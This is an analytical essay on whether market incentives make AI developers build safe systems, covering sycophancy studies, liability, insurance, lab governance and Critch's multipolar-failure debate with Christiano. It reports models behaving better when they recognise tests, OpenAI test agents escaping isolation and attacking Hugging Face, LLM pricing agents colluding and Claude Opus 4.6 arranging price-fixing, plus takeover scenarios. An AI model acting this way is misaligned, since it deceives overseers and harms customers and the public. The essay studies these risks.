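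Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks, most of whom discussed personal problems with one of these systems every other day. Users of the sycophantic system felt more understood by it as the weeks went on, whereas they should have tired of the flattery if it were an experience quality. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than users of the neutral system (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). That difference is too small for a user to notice in her own life or trace to a chatbot.

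In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, a separate team, Naveed and Fain (2026), gave one OpenAI model four sets of instructions. One version had to put accuracy ahead of agreement, two had to be sycophantic to different degrees, and one had no special instructions. After a user repeatedly pushed a wrong answer, the accurate version still had 81.9% of answers right, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the most sycophantic. Then 200 people each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. On a five-point scale, average satisfaction was 3.76 for the accurate version and 4.41 for the ordinary one, and people also trusted the accurate version less.

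But the two sycophantic versions scored no better than the ordinary one. If this holds more generally, companies gain little by making their models more flattering but lose customer approval by making them less flattering. Naveed and Fain could not tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or how the accurate version expressed it. A developer might avoid part of the loss by training the model to disagree more politely.

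Other evidence suggests that people's preferences are less to blame than these studies imply. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three large collections of human choices between AI answers, of the kind that companies use in training. People did tend to choose the more agreeable answer, but only slightly, and often when the user was right. However, when a user made an unfounded moral or interpersonal claim, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models, chose the more agreeable answer 23 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. In a collection that sampled people from five countries to study diverse values, people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer to such claims. These results, from researchers at Meta, which sells AI products, suggest that a company can get less flattering training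 data by choosing carefully whom it asks and how. But Chatbot Arena's users are probably more like ordinary customers, and a company that wants to please its customers has little reason to ask anyone else.

Some users notice flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who stopped trusting ChatGPT's judgement once they realised it would validate any position, but only about 1.3% of the discussions it covers reported this problem. None of these studies measured whether people would pay for a more honest assistant or cancel a flattering one, which would be stronger evidence about the market than a stated wish to return.

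### Making hidden defects visible

Business customers can uncover hidden defects because they have more at stake than someone chatting about a quarrel, and more means to investigate. A bank that wants AI to answer complaints can run several models on thousands of old cases and compare the results with its staff's decisions. If the system it buys goes wrong later, the bank can move to a competitor, and the OpenRouter figures suggest that some business customers switch within weeks. A developer that expects customers to test and switch has a reason to find the defects first.

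Independent testing can do the same for buyers who cannot investigate for themselves. A driver cannot judge how a car will behave in a crash, but she can look up its safety rating before she buys it. Published sycophancy scores could similarly help people compare chatbots, and researchers have already built the tests. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that drugs, cars and aircraft were subject to independent testing and compulsory disclosure, and that AI had no equivalent.

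This reply is convincing for defects that a test can trigger. A bank can test a model on old complaints to find out whether it often misreads them, but that test will not show whether a model that handles complaints well would behave badly if it gained control of the payment system. Testers can simulate that situation, but the result is informative only if the model behaves in the simulation as it would in reality.

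There is evidence that AI models sometimes behave better when they think they are being tested. In September 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* with OpenAI. After the researchers trained models not to break rules covertly, the models covertly broke rules much less often in tests. But the models' written reasoning sometimes mentioned that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert rule-breaking less likely. They could not rule out that part of the improvement came from models recognising the tests.

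Suppose one system in ten is dangerous, and a test passes every safe system and catches nine out of ten dangerous ones. A system that passes then has about a 1% chance of being dangerous. Now suppose that dangerous systems recognise the test 80% of the time and behave well when they do. The test then catches only 18% of them, and a system that passes has about an 8% chance of being dangerous. The buyer sees the same certificate in both cases, but learns very little in the second, because the chance was already only 10% before the test.

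Something similar happened with Volkswagen's diesel cars. Their software recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution properly only during them. Researchers discovered this by measuring exhaust on the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a model could learn to behave differently under test without its developer intending or knowing it. The remedy for AI would also be to study it in ordinary use. However, Strauss and colleagues note that developers hold the records this requires, including user conversations and safety incident reports, and that outside researchers have little access to them.

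Testers can make their simulations more realistic, and developers can look for signs that a model recognises when it is being tested. Both take time and money. If two developers report equally clean results, but only one has spent months checking that its model did not get them by recognising the tests, customers have no reason to pay that developer more unless it can prove the difference to them.

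## Harms that the developer does not pay for

A developer could find every hidden defect in its model, know exactly how likely the model is to cause a disaster, and still have a financial reason to release it. Most of the people a disaster would hurt are neither the developer's customers nor its owners, so their losses are an externality that the developer does not pay for.

### How much risk a company would accept

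The figures in this example are illustrative. A company worth $1 trillion can earn an extra $200 billion by releasing a model now instead of after more safety work. The release has a probability p of causing a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people and destroys the company. If the company cares only about its own money, it gains from early release as long as

p × $1 trillion < $200 billion,

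so it will accept any risk below 20%.

Society would lose the people as well as the company. Put the value of each life at $1 million, which is very low (US government departments generally use more than $10 million when they assess safety rules). Eight billion lives then come to $8,000 trillion, and early release is worthwhile for society only if

p × $8,000 trillion < $200 billion,

which means a risk below 0.0025%, or one in 40,000. The company would accept 8,000 times as much risk as society, even though both agree about what p is.

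The example leaves out what other people gain from having the model sooner. If the total benefit were ten times the company's earnings, society would accept a risk of up to 0.025%, and the company's limit would still be 800 times higher. Counting future generations would lower society's limit.

### Whether it matters that the owners would die too

In AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), Katja Grace argued that a person can care a great deal about human survival and still knowingly add to the risk of extinction, because the added risk is small or far in the future, while the benefit is large and immediate. A company's owners and managers might therefore take such risks even though extinction would harm them too.

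One of her examples is a customer who can pay $100 for an AI lawyer or $10,000 for a human one. He believes that such systems are gradually taking control away from humanity, but his own purchase makes almost no difference to that, so he chooses the AI and saves $9,900. Another is someone deciding whether to deploy the largest model yet built. This person thinks there is a 1% chance that the model will end humanity, and values humanity's future at most ten times as much as their own career. To them, the expected loss from going ahead is at most a tenth of the value of their career, and they would lose more than that by calling off the project.

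Fear of death narrows the gap more for some decision-makers than for others. In the example above, a founder who owns 2% of the company gains $4 billion from early release. In a catastrophe, she would lose her $20 billion stake and her life. If she values her own life and her family's at another $20 billion, she breaks even at a 10% risk. But a person with $20 billion has little use for $4 billion more, so a founder who wanted only money and survival might well refuse a 1% risk. Someone with $1,000 of shares would gain $200. If she values her life at $1 million, she breaks even at a risk of about 0.02%, only eight times society's limit. But small shareholders do not decide when to release models, and few of them could estimate the risk.

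The objection is therefore a good answer to the idea that rich founders would gamble with everyone's lives just to get richer. It is a weaker answer when founders are driven by ambition or believe that somebody else will build the same thing. Suppose a founder puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% if her company releases its model and 4.5% if it holds back, since rivals will release similar models anyway. Holding back lowers her own chance of dying by only half a percentage point. AI Impacts points out that people who would never deploy a dangerous system if the choice were theirs alone may deploy it when they expect others to. In formal models of AI races, the danger grows with the number of rivals.

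### Why companies produce too little safety knowledge, and publish some of it

A method for making models safer becomes a public good once its inventor publishes it. If such a method cost $100 million to develop and were worth $40 million to each of five developers, they would gain $200 million together, but none of them would have a reason to pay for it alone. They could share the cost, but each would do better if the other four paid. The $200 million also excludes the benefit to everyone else the method would protect.

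Companies still publish some safety research. OpenAI published its work on human feedback and its joint study with Apollo Research on models that recognise tests. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, said in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) that Anthropic had done a fairly good job of studying what its models can do and publishing some version of the results. A developer that needs a safety method for its own products has already paid to develop it, and may lose little by sharing it if the method does not reveal how to make models more capable. Researchers want credit for their work, so a company that lets them publish can recruit more easily. Each developer also has a selfish reason to help its rivals avoid accidents, because an accident at one can bring distrust and new rules for all of them.

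Companies have less reason to share records of their own failures. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published technical reports about the attack. It also told California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November. Bonta alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all these incidents and answered his subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. Other developers could learn a lot from such records, but lawyers could also use them to sue OpenAI.

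### Making developers liable

Tort law lets people who have suffered harm sue whoever caused it. If a company expects to pay for all the damage it does, the externality disappears, and the company will take precautions whenever they cost less than the harm they prevent.

This depends on the company being able to pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell analysed defendants whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause. A factory with $1 million in assets that could do $10 million of damage has reason to spend on precautions as if the damage were only $1 million. The AI company in the example above would already lose its whole $1 trillion in a catastrophe, and nobody would be left to sue it, so making it liable as well does not change its 20% limit.

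In Noema, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, made the same point about smaller disasters. If an AI system killed a million people, compensation would bankrupt its developer and exceed any plausible insurance coverage. The developer therefore has no financial reason to care whether one million or ten million people would die.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes collecting damages for a catastrophe before it happens. When an AI system causes harm that its developer can pay for, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that the developer also risked. For example, a release might carry a one-in-a-million chance of the catastrophe described above, for an expected harm of $8 billion, and a 10% chance of a smaller accident with the same underlying cause. If the court awarded $80 billion whenever the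 smaller accident happened, the developer would expect to pay $8 billion, equal to the expected harm from the catastrophe.

The law would have to change first. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil says that American courts generally require victims to prove negligence and greatly limit punitive damages. He wants strict liability, under which a developer pays even if nobody can prove it was careless. The law already applies this rule to people who keep wild animals or blast with dynamite. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. If the smaller accident did $100 million of damage, Weil's punitive award in the example above would be 800 times the compensation. A court would also need a defensible estimate of a one-in-a-million risk, and the two sides' experts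 could easily differ by a factor of a thousand.

Shavell's problem also returns at higher levels of risk. At society's limit of one in 40,000, the expected harm is $200 billion, so a court would have to award $2 trillion after an accident that had a 10% chance of happening. A company worth $1 trillion cannot pay that. Its 10% chance of losing everything is an expected loss of $100 billion, which is less than the $200 billion that early release brings in.

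Another objection is that developers might learn to prevent small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil accepts that this is a danger. He would set punitive damages much higher when the precautions that would have stopped the accident would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe. That gives developers a better reason to fix underlying causes, but it makes the court's task even harder. Weil also concedes that liability is unlikely to deter a catastrophe that is not preceded by near misses. A model that behaves well until it can seize control could cause such a catastrophe.

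Weil says that most of his critics doubt either that AI poses catastrophic risks or that his reforms are politically feasible. Others accept the risk but disagree about the remedy. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued that tort law should mainly fill gaps until governments regulate frontier AI properly. Weil replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability should be central because it addresses the core problem directly. His case is strongest where the developer knows more about its model than any regulator does, because liability leaves the choice of precautions to the developer. That advantage mostly disappears when the harm is too large for anyone to pay for.

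### What the California case might change

California's lawsuit against OpenAI follows the kind of near miss Weil had in mind. Bonta alleges that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, and that OpenAI should have foreseen the attack because it was using a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. He accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and of creating a public nuisance. He argues in part that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its value to society, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The court would therefore have to consider harm that has not happened yet.

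The penalties are small compared with Weil's. California seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two named defendants. The agents took about 17,000 actions during the attack, and if every one counted as a violation by both defendants, the total would be $85 million. OpenAI took in more than that on an average day last quarter. A court could reach a far larger sum by counting every customer whom OpenAI misled. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to change how it tests models, a change that could matter more than the fines.

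No court has ruled on the case. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the state was singling out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He listed steps the company had taken since July, including strengthening its safeguards and publishing independent reports. Most of these steps came before the lawsuit, so it cannot have caused them, although the fear of being sued may have contributed. At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users.

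### Insurance

Insurance can make a company pay for a risk before anything goes wrong. If a developer must carry $10 billion of cover and its insurer estimates a 2% chance of a full claim each year, the premium will be at least $200 million. Safety work that halves the risk saves the developer $100 million a year. Insurers may also insist on inspections. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company did this for factory boilers from 1866, when boiler explosions were common.

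Shavell noted that companies unable to pay for the harm they cause have less reason to buy insurance, since they would be paying to cover losses they could otherwise escape. Weil therefore wants the law to require insurance. Harvard College (2026) announced a talk in which he would propose insurance requirements that increase with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, alongside strict liability and punitive damages. This requirement would help pay the $2 trillion award that the company above could not afford, but only if insurers were willing to cover punitive damages and the law let them.

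Insurers do best with many small, independent losses that they can predict from past claims, such as car accidents. Frontier AI has a short record of accidents, and a single fault in a popular model could affect a million customers on the same day. For the largest losses, the insurer is in the same position as the developer, because it never pays more than its policy limit and so has no reason to charge extra for the chance that the damage goes far beyond it. Governments tend to respond to such risks as the United States did with nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor operators must carry private insurance and pay into a shared pool after a large accident, but the law caps their total liability, and the public bears the risk of any damage above the cap.

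Weil's insurance requirement is still a proposal, so nobody can say yet how developers would respond to it.

### OpenAI's profit cap and its promise to help a rival

Liability and insurance change how much a company pays for the risks it takes, but they don't change its aims. The founders of some AI companies tried to change those aims by limiting what investors could earn or by giving power to people with no financial stake in the company.

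OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. It capped investors' returns and reserved everything above the caps for the nonprofit. Microsoft, which first invested $1 billion, could receive at most 100 times that investment, according to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* (2026). A cap weakens the motive to take big risks for very large profits. Microsoft had much the same incentives as any other investor until it reached the cap, but once it had received $100 billion, a risky release that might double OpenAI's profits would have earned it nothing more on that investment.

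In its 2018 charter, OpenAI also promised to stop competing with and start helping any rival that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years. This could remove the pressure to cut corners when doing so would be most dangerous, but OpenAI itself would have to decide whether a rival was close enough and careful enough to deserve its help.

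The nonprofit's power over the company was tested in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying it had lost confidence in him. He returned five days later. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* describes the pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff, who held valuable shares. The directors had the legal right to ignore profits, but they could not run the company without its employees and its main investor. The episode is weaker evidence about safety, because the board did not say it had dismissed Altman to stop a dangerous model.

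Investors also helped to end OpenAI's profit cap. In late 2024 they put in $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless the company became a more conventional business without caps.

### What the 2025 restructuring changed

OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, after negotiating with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The directors of such a corporation must consider its stated mission and other people's interests as well as those of shareholders. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. It will receive more if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. An advisory jury rejected Elon Musk's claim that the conversion had betrayed the original charity, as Atkins (2026) reported in *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit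 Restructuring*.

Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that most of the money OpenAI might make is in futures where its profits exceed $1 trillion, and those were the profits the caps had reserved for the nonprofit. The new shares give the Foundation something even if OpenAI is only moderately successful, but they also give it a reason to want fast growth. Not For Private Gain, which had campaigned against the original plan, warned in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the bonus for a tenfold rise could bias the Foundation's decisions about releasing models.

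The same group still thought the final terms were much better than OpenAI's first proposal. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits humanity. A Foundation committee can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Directors who consider only the mission should use something like society's limit of 0.0025% from the example above, although they could also argue that humanity benefits from getting AI sooner.

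The committee has used its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had formally asked twice for models to be delayed, and that its requests for information had caused other delays. Not For Private Gain (2026) reported this testimony but also described warnings that came before the Hugging Face attack. On 27 June, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later, and the attack followed within days. The public does not know whether anyone told the committee about these warnings. The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they had their own staff to help oversee the company.

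Most of the people who must restrain the company also run it. According to the *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), compiled by critics, all but two of the Foundation's eleven directors also sat on the company's board by October 2026. The exceptions were Kolter and Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who had argued with Critch about markets in 2020.

The status of the promise to help a rival is uncertain. The attorneys general made the company adopt the charter as its guiding principles, but the promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would be legally binding. Euronews (2026) noted that OpenAI left the promise out of a new statement of principles in April 2026. In September, Not For Private Gain was still asking OpenAI to confirm that the promise stood and explain how it would keep the promise.

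### Anthropic's trust and its stock-market listing

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and chose a different corporate structure. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, appoints four of the seven directors. As NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, the trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, directly, but a board they had chosen could.

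Anthropic's founders keep a great deal of control. One of the trust's four directors needs the consent of a committee that the founders are likely to control, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. Reuters' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that the seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. They can also dissolve the trust if all seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders agree. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a dispute over whether to delay a model, founders and employees could together neutralise the trustees.

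This protects Anthropic from outside investors better than from its own leaders. When it listed on 19 November 2026, each founder's stake was worth more than $20 billion, and its 5,300 employees together held an estimated $232 billion. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which reduces what they gain from a risky release, but thousands of employees have a financial reason to dislike delays. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its mission could lead to decisions that hurt the share price. At the listing, Amodei said the company would "not bend to either business nor political pressure."

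Anthropic has delayed models both before and after the listing. In April 2026 it restricted Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems, to selected partners. A related model with extra safeguards went on general sale in June. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that agreement between the founders and the trust had helped with this delay, but that they believed they were ahead of their rivals at the time. Eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, while smaller research runs continued. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company was moving engineers to safety and security work.

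These delays show that a company with this structure can give up some speed. They are weak evidence that the trust is responsible for them, because the founders wanted the delays too. A delay that the founders opposed would be a better test of the trust's influence.

### The windfall clause

Under a windfall clause, companies promise to donate a large share of any extremely large profits from AI. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020, mainly to share the benefits of AI. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), Bova, Müller and Harack asked whether it could also make developers more careful.

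They used an existing model of an AI race. Each company has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance of avoiding disaster if that company wins. Safety slows it down, so the company with the highest capability minus safety wins. A disaster is worth nothing to anyone. The model's measure of rivalry, called enmity (e), says how bad it is to lose to a rival, from 0 if losing is as good as winning to 1 if it is as bad as disaster. When companies know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, it chooses

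safety = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1.

A leader with an advantage of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

The clause makes losing less painful, because part of the winner's prize goes to causes that the losers also value. If the winner donates a share τ of the prize, and d measures how bad companies think it is for the money to go to those causes, the enmity that drives their choices falls to

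e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τd).

Suppose d is 0.2, so companies value a donated dollar at 80 cents. A promise to give away about 65% of the prize reduces enmity from 0.5 to 0.2, and the leader then chooses full safety. The leader keeps 35% of the prize and values the donated part at another 52%, so its expected payoff is 0.87. Without the promise, its expected payoff would be 0.40, because it would have a 60% chance of getting nothing.

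Bova and colleagues found that companies often have a reason to sign a clause, and that the range of clauses they would accept usually grows as the race becomes more dangerous. But a leader that is far enough ahead to choose full safety anyway would only lose money by signing. The model also leaves out the externality discussed above, because the companies' payoffs don't include harm to outsiders. It assumes that companies' own losses are enough to make them careful, which is why they choose full safety once the race is less intense.

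The promise is hard to enforce, because a company that has just won control of the most valuable technology in history might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts. Bova and colleagues also assume that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. OpenAI's profit cap, the nearest real equivalent, applied only to OpenAI, so an investor who disliked it could invest in a rival without one.

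## Aligned systems that do harm together

Liability, insurance and profit caps act on a single company whose model does damage. They help less when many AI systems each do what their owners want but cause harm in combination. In 2021, Critch thought this kind of failure was more likely to cause human extinction than a single AI system taking over the world. If he is right, the claim that market incentives are sufficient for alignment is false, because companies could align every system with its customer and still leave humanity in danger.

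### Critch's argument

Critch set out the argument piecemeal in the Future of Life Institute podcast. Put together, it runs:

1. Companies sell to particular customers, so they make each AI system serve the customer who pays for it.
2. Some of what these systems do will cause externalities, like the pollution from Alice's car.
3. Nobody has the job of preventing harm that comes from the combined behaviour of many companies' systems.
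4. Humans need conditions that machines do not.
5. An economy run by machines could therefore destroy those conditions and keep going.

Competition makes the second step worse. A country that gives up fossil fuels early pays for the change itself and falls behind its rivals, while the whole world shares the benefit. Critch illustrates the third step with a patient who sees a neurologist and gets a huge bill because nobody obtained the insurer's approval. The doctor, the clinic's administrator, the insurer and the patient could each have checked, and none of them wanted this result. Critch expects the public to hold AI companies to account for failures that are plainly theirs, but he worries about failures that arise between companies, industries or countries.

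The third step is too strong as a general statement, because governments are responsible for controlling pollution and often do. It holds best between countries, where no authority can impose a rule on everyone. The fifth step also requires machines that can mine, build and repair without people, which today's data centres and factories cannot do. The argument shows only that such an outcome is possible. In 2021 Critch estimated its chance at 10% or more this century, compared with at most about 3% for a takeover by a single system, but he did not derive either number.

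### Why Critch prefers "delegation"

Critch thinks the word "alignment" suggests a story with two characters, humanity and AI, in which AI only has to learn what humanity wants. Real institutions involve many people with more complicated relationships. A board delegates to a chief executive, who delegates to staff. Voters delegate to officials, whose staff both serve and control the voters. The people in these chains disagree about what a good result would be. For example, some would accept a 1% chance of death to double their lifespan, and others would refuse.

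So he talks about delegation, and treats alignment as one part of most delegation problems. He considers a shortcut in which somebody builds a superintelligent machine, aligns it with its creator and asks it how to organise society. He calls this mathematically valid but expects it to fail because powerful institutions would fight over whose machine got to answer.

In the comments on his November 2020 post, Critch wrote that he instead wanted AI systems to fit into society as well as serve their users. Outsiders should be able to see what a system is doing and tell that it is fair and beneficial. Otherwise people will fight over it, even if it serves its user perfectly. Customers have little reason to pay for these qualities.

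### The Production Web

Critch's November 2020 post contained no concrete story of how humanity would die out. He supplied several in 2021, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. The main one, the Production Web, goes like this:

1. Researchers publish a method that combines language skills with planning. Rival companies use it to build software that advises managers, and managers soon let the software run their staff directly.
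2. Companies that automate their decisions work faster and strike better deals. The rest copy them or fall behind.
3. Highly automated companies in mining, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing trade more and more with one another. Eventually they need nothing from outside the group, and they replace their remaining workers, with generous payoffs.
4. Goods become very cheap. The companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so regulators lose the paper trail. Even board members cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or merely keeping them content. Courts that look for harm to consumers find only low prices.
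5. People realise that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival. By then they depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot shut down the well-defended factories. Production slowly uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until humans can no longer survive.

Critch then changes the details, but the ending stays the same. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate themselves to keep up, and countries that regulate strictly lose business to countries that don't. He calls the pattern a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same outcome whichever people, companies or machines carry out each step. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. If one person wanders off, she rejoins the others, and the group gets there whoever is in front.

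In the Production Web, competitive pressure to produce plays this role. Aligning or closing one company would not stop the process, because another would take its place. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised Critch on the idea, said that the explanation lies less in any particular firm than in the structure of the market, such as whether it has monopolies, unions or captured regulators. Critch wants researchers to work on both the goals of individual systems and the pressure between them.

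### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano thought the story relied on the very failure it was meant to do without. He asked why the shareholders end up with so little. A company whose AI systems were aligned with its owners would also automate fully, trade quickly and invest nearly everything it earned, but it would use the proceeds as the owners wished. If food and oxygen ran short, its systems would work as hard to secure them as to secure electricity for the factories. Long before that, an aligned automated chief executive would explain to the board where things were heading.

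Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, made the same case for governments. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China together produced about 40% of the world's output, and he thought their share of AI and computing was even larger. They already regulate companies over much smaller dangers. Leaders with honest AI advisers would learn that unregulated competition was going to kill them too. Shulman expected them to respond as they have to the threat of nuclear war, where the danger to themselves is obvious, rather than as they have to climate change. He granted that the United States and China might still knowingly take enormous risks, though he thought it unlikely.

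Critch answered that loyal systems would lose the chance to give such warnings. At first the automated chief executive consults the board regularly. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to consult less. The chief executive warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less well, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop cutting back on consultation, but they reach no agreement, and antitrust law may discourage them from trying.

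He also objected to calling a system simply aligned or misaligned, because alignment comes in degrees and small shortfalls add up. If each decision has a 99.99% chance of being acceptable, the chance that 10,000 independent decisions are all acceptable is only about 37%. But this matters only if nobody corrects the mistakes along the way, and whether anybody would is disputed.

### What they disagree about

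Christiano and Critch disagree partly about what "aligned" means. Christiano considers a system clearly misaligned if it keeps its owner happy with each decision while drifting away from what she really wants. Critch would call the same system fairly well aligned, since it follows her instructions under the conditions that competition imposes.

The rest concerns how much it costs to keep human interests in charge. If consulting the board costs a company 1% of its output, the board can insist on it. If it halves the company's speed, a board that insists may lose its market. Christiano thinks the unavoidable cost is tiny. He imagined an economy in which people save 99% of their income on average and one person saves only 95%, spending the rest on living well. By the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, he estimated, that person's share of it would have fallen by about half. If wealth grows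 in proportion to the savings rate, the loss is smaller still:

10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69,

so the person keeps about 69% of the original share.

Critch replied that the early advantage of ignoring human values could be much larger. Groups that only want to expand share a simple goal, so he expected them to cooperate more easily than groups with complicated human aims. Christiano asked for an example. He argued that a Chinese and an American manufacturer gain nothing by giving each other their trade secrets, and asked why their machines would do it. Critch suggested that automated companies might at least agree to charge each other lower prices. Christiano's argument is stronger on this point, because Critch did not show why companies with loyal machines could not make the same bargains.

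Critch's companion story, the flash war, is harder to answer. Two countries build AI systems that detect attacks and retaliate automatically, each hoping to deter the other. One system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone, though neither system was disloyal. Shulman responded to a similar case by arguing that AI good enough to be trusted with nuclear weapons should also be good at forecasting such a disaster. Safety then depends on the AI being competent and giving honest warnings, as well as being loyal, and on leaders heeding those warnings.

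Rohin Shah, summarising the debate, judged that the Production Web needs two failures, one of alignment and one of coordination, and that largely fixing either would make it implausible. Critch agreed. If alignment in Christiano's demanding sense would prevent the disaster, then this story does not refute the sufficiency claim, and the doubt moves back to the demand claim. Boards in the story buy systems aligned well enough to keep using, which may be all that competition rewards. Christiano asked how Critch could expect commercial incentives to solve single/single alignment and also tell a story in which shareholders lose everything.

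### A test with pricing agents

An agent that sets prices can be completely loyal to a shop while harming the shop's customers. Economists often study pricing with a simulated market in which two firms sell similar products. In a standard version, each unit costs $1 to make. If each firm sets its most profitable price given the other's, both charge about $1.47. If they priced as one monopoly, they would charge about $1.92 and each earn about 50% more profit.

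Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer put AI models into this kind of market in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). Two copies of GPT-4 each set prices for one firm over 300 rounds. They could see past prices and sales and leave notes for themselves, but could not talk to each other. Each had instructions to maximise its own firm's long-run profit, with no mention of collusion. The agents still settled on prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected prices, which were higher with a warning against undermining profitability than with a statement that a lower price sells more. In their notes, the agents wrote about avoiding price wars.

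In a 2026 test by Andon Labs, a company that has AI models run simulated businesses, agents ran competing vending machines and could communicate with each other. Each had instructions to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. Claude Opus 4.6 recruited its three competitors into a price-fixing deal that set standard items at $2.50 and water at $3.

These results support Critch's view of ordinary harms. Each agent served its owner, and making it more loyal would not have helped the customers. Existing institutions deal with only part of the problem. Competition law forbids the vending-machine deal, but American law generally allows firms to keep prices high without an agreement, as the GPT-4 agents did.

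The shop owners in these experiments gain from high prices, so a loyal agent has nothing to warn them about, whereas the owners in the Production Web die with everyone else, which gives loyal agents every reason to warn them. The agents in the experiments were also rather good at cooperating when their owners profited from it, which is the ability Christiano is counting on. So the experiments show that aligned systems can do harm together, but they are weak evidence that such systems would destroy their own owners.

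### Gradual disempowerment

The Production Web ends with companies that nobody can stop. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state without any system disobeying its instructions. The paper uses "disempowerment" to mean that people can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. One of its co-authors, Krueger, also wrote ARCHES with Critch.

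Kulveit and colleagues start from the idea that institutions serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, and institutions need people to do the work. In their view, the importance of this dependence is easy to underestimate because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to workers. Most people can afford coffee because somebody needs their work. If AI does that work more cheaply, they lose the income, and businesses produce for whoever still has money to spend. In the milder version, people stay rich through shares or government payments but make fewer and fewer of the decisions. In the harsher one, AI businesses outbid them for land and energy, so necessities become unaffordable even as the economy booms. *Who's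 in Charge?*, a 2026 study of how people use AI models, adds that workers will probably fall behind teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If such teams are more efficient but their output drifts from human values, the process could begin while people still hold the jobs.

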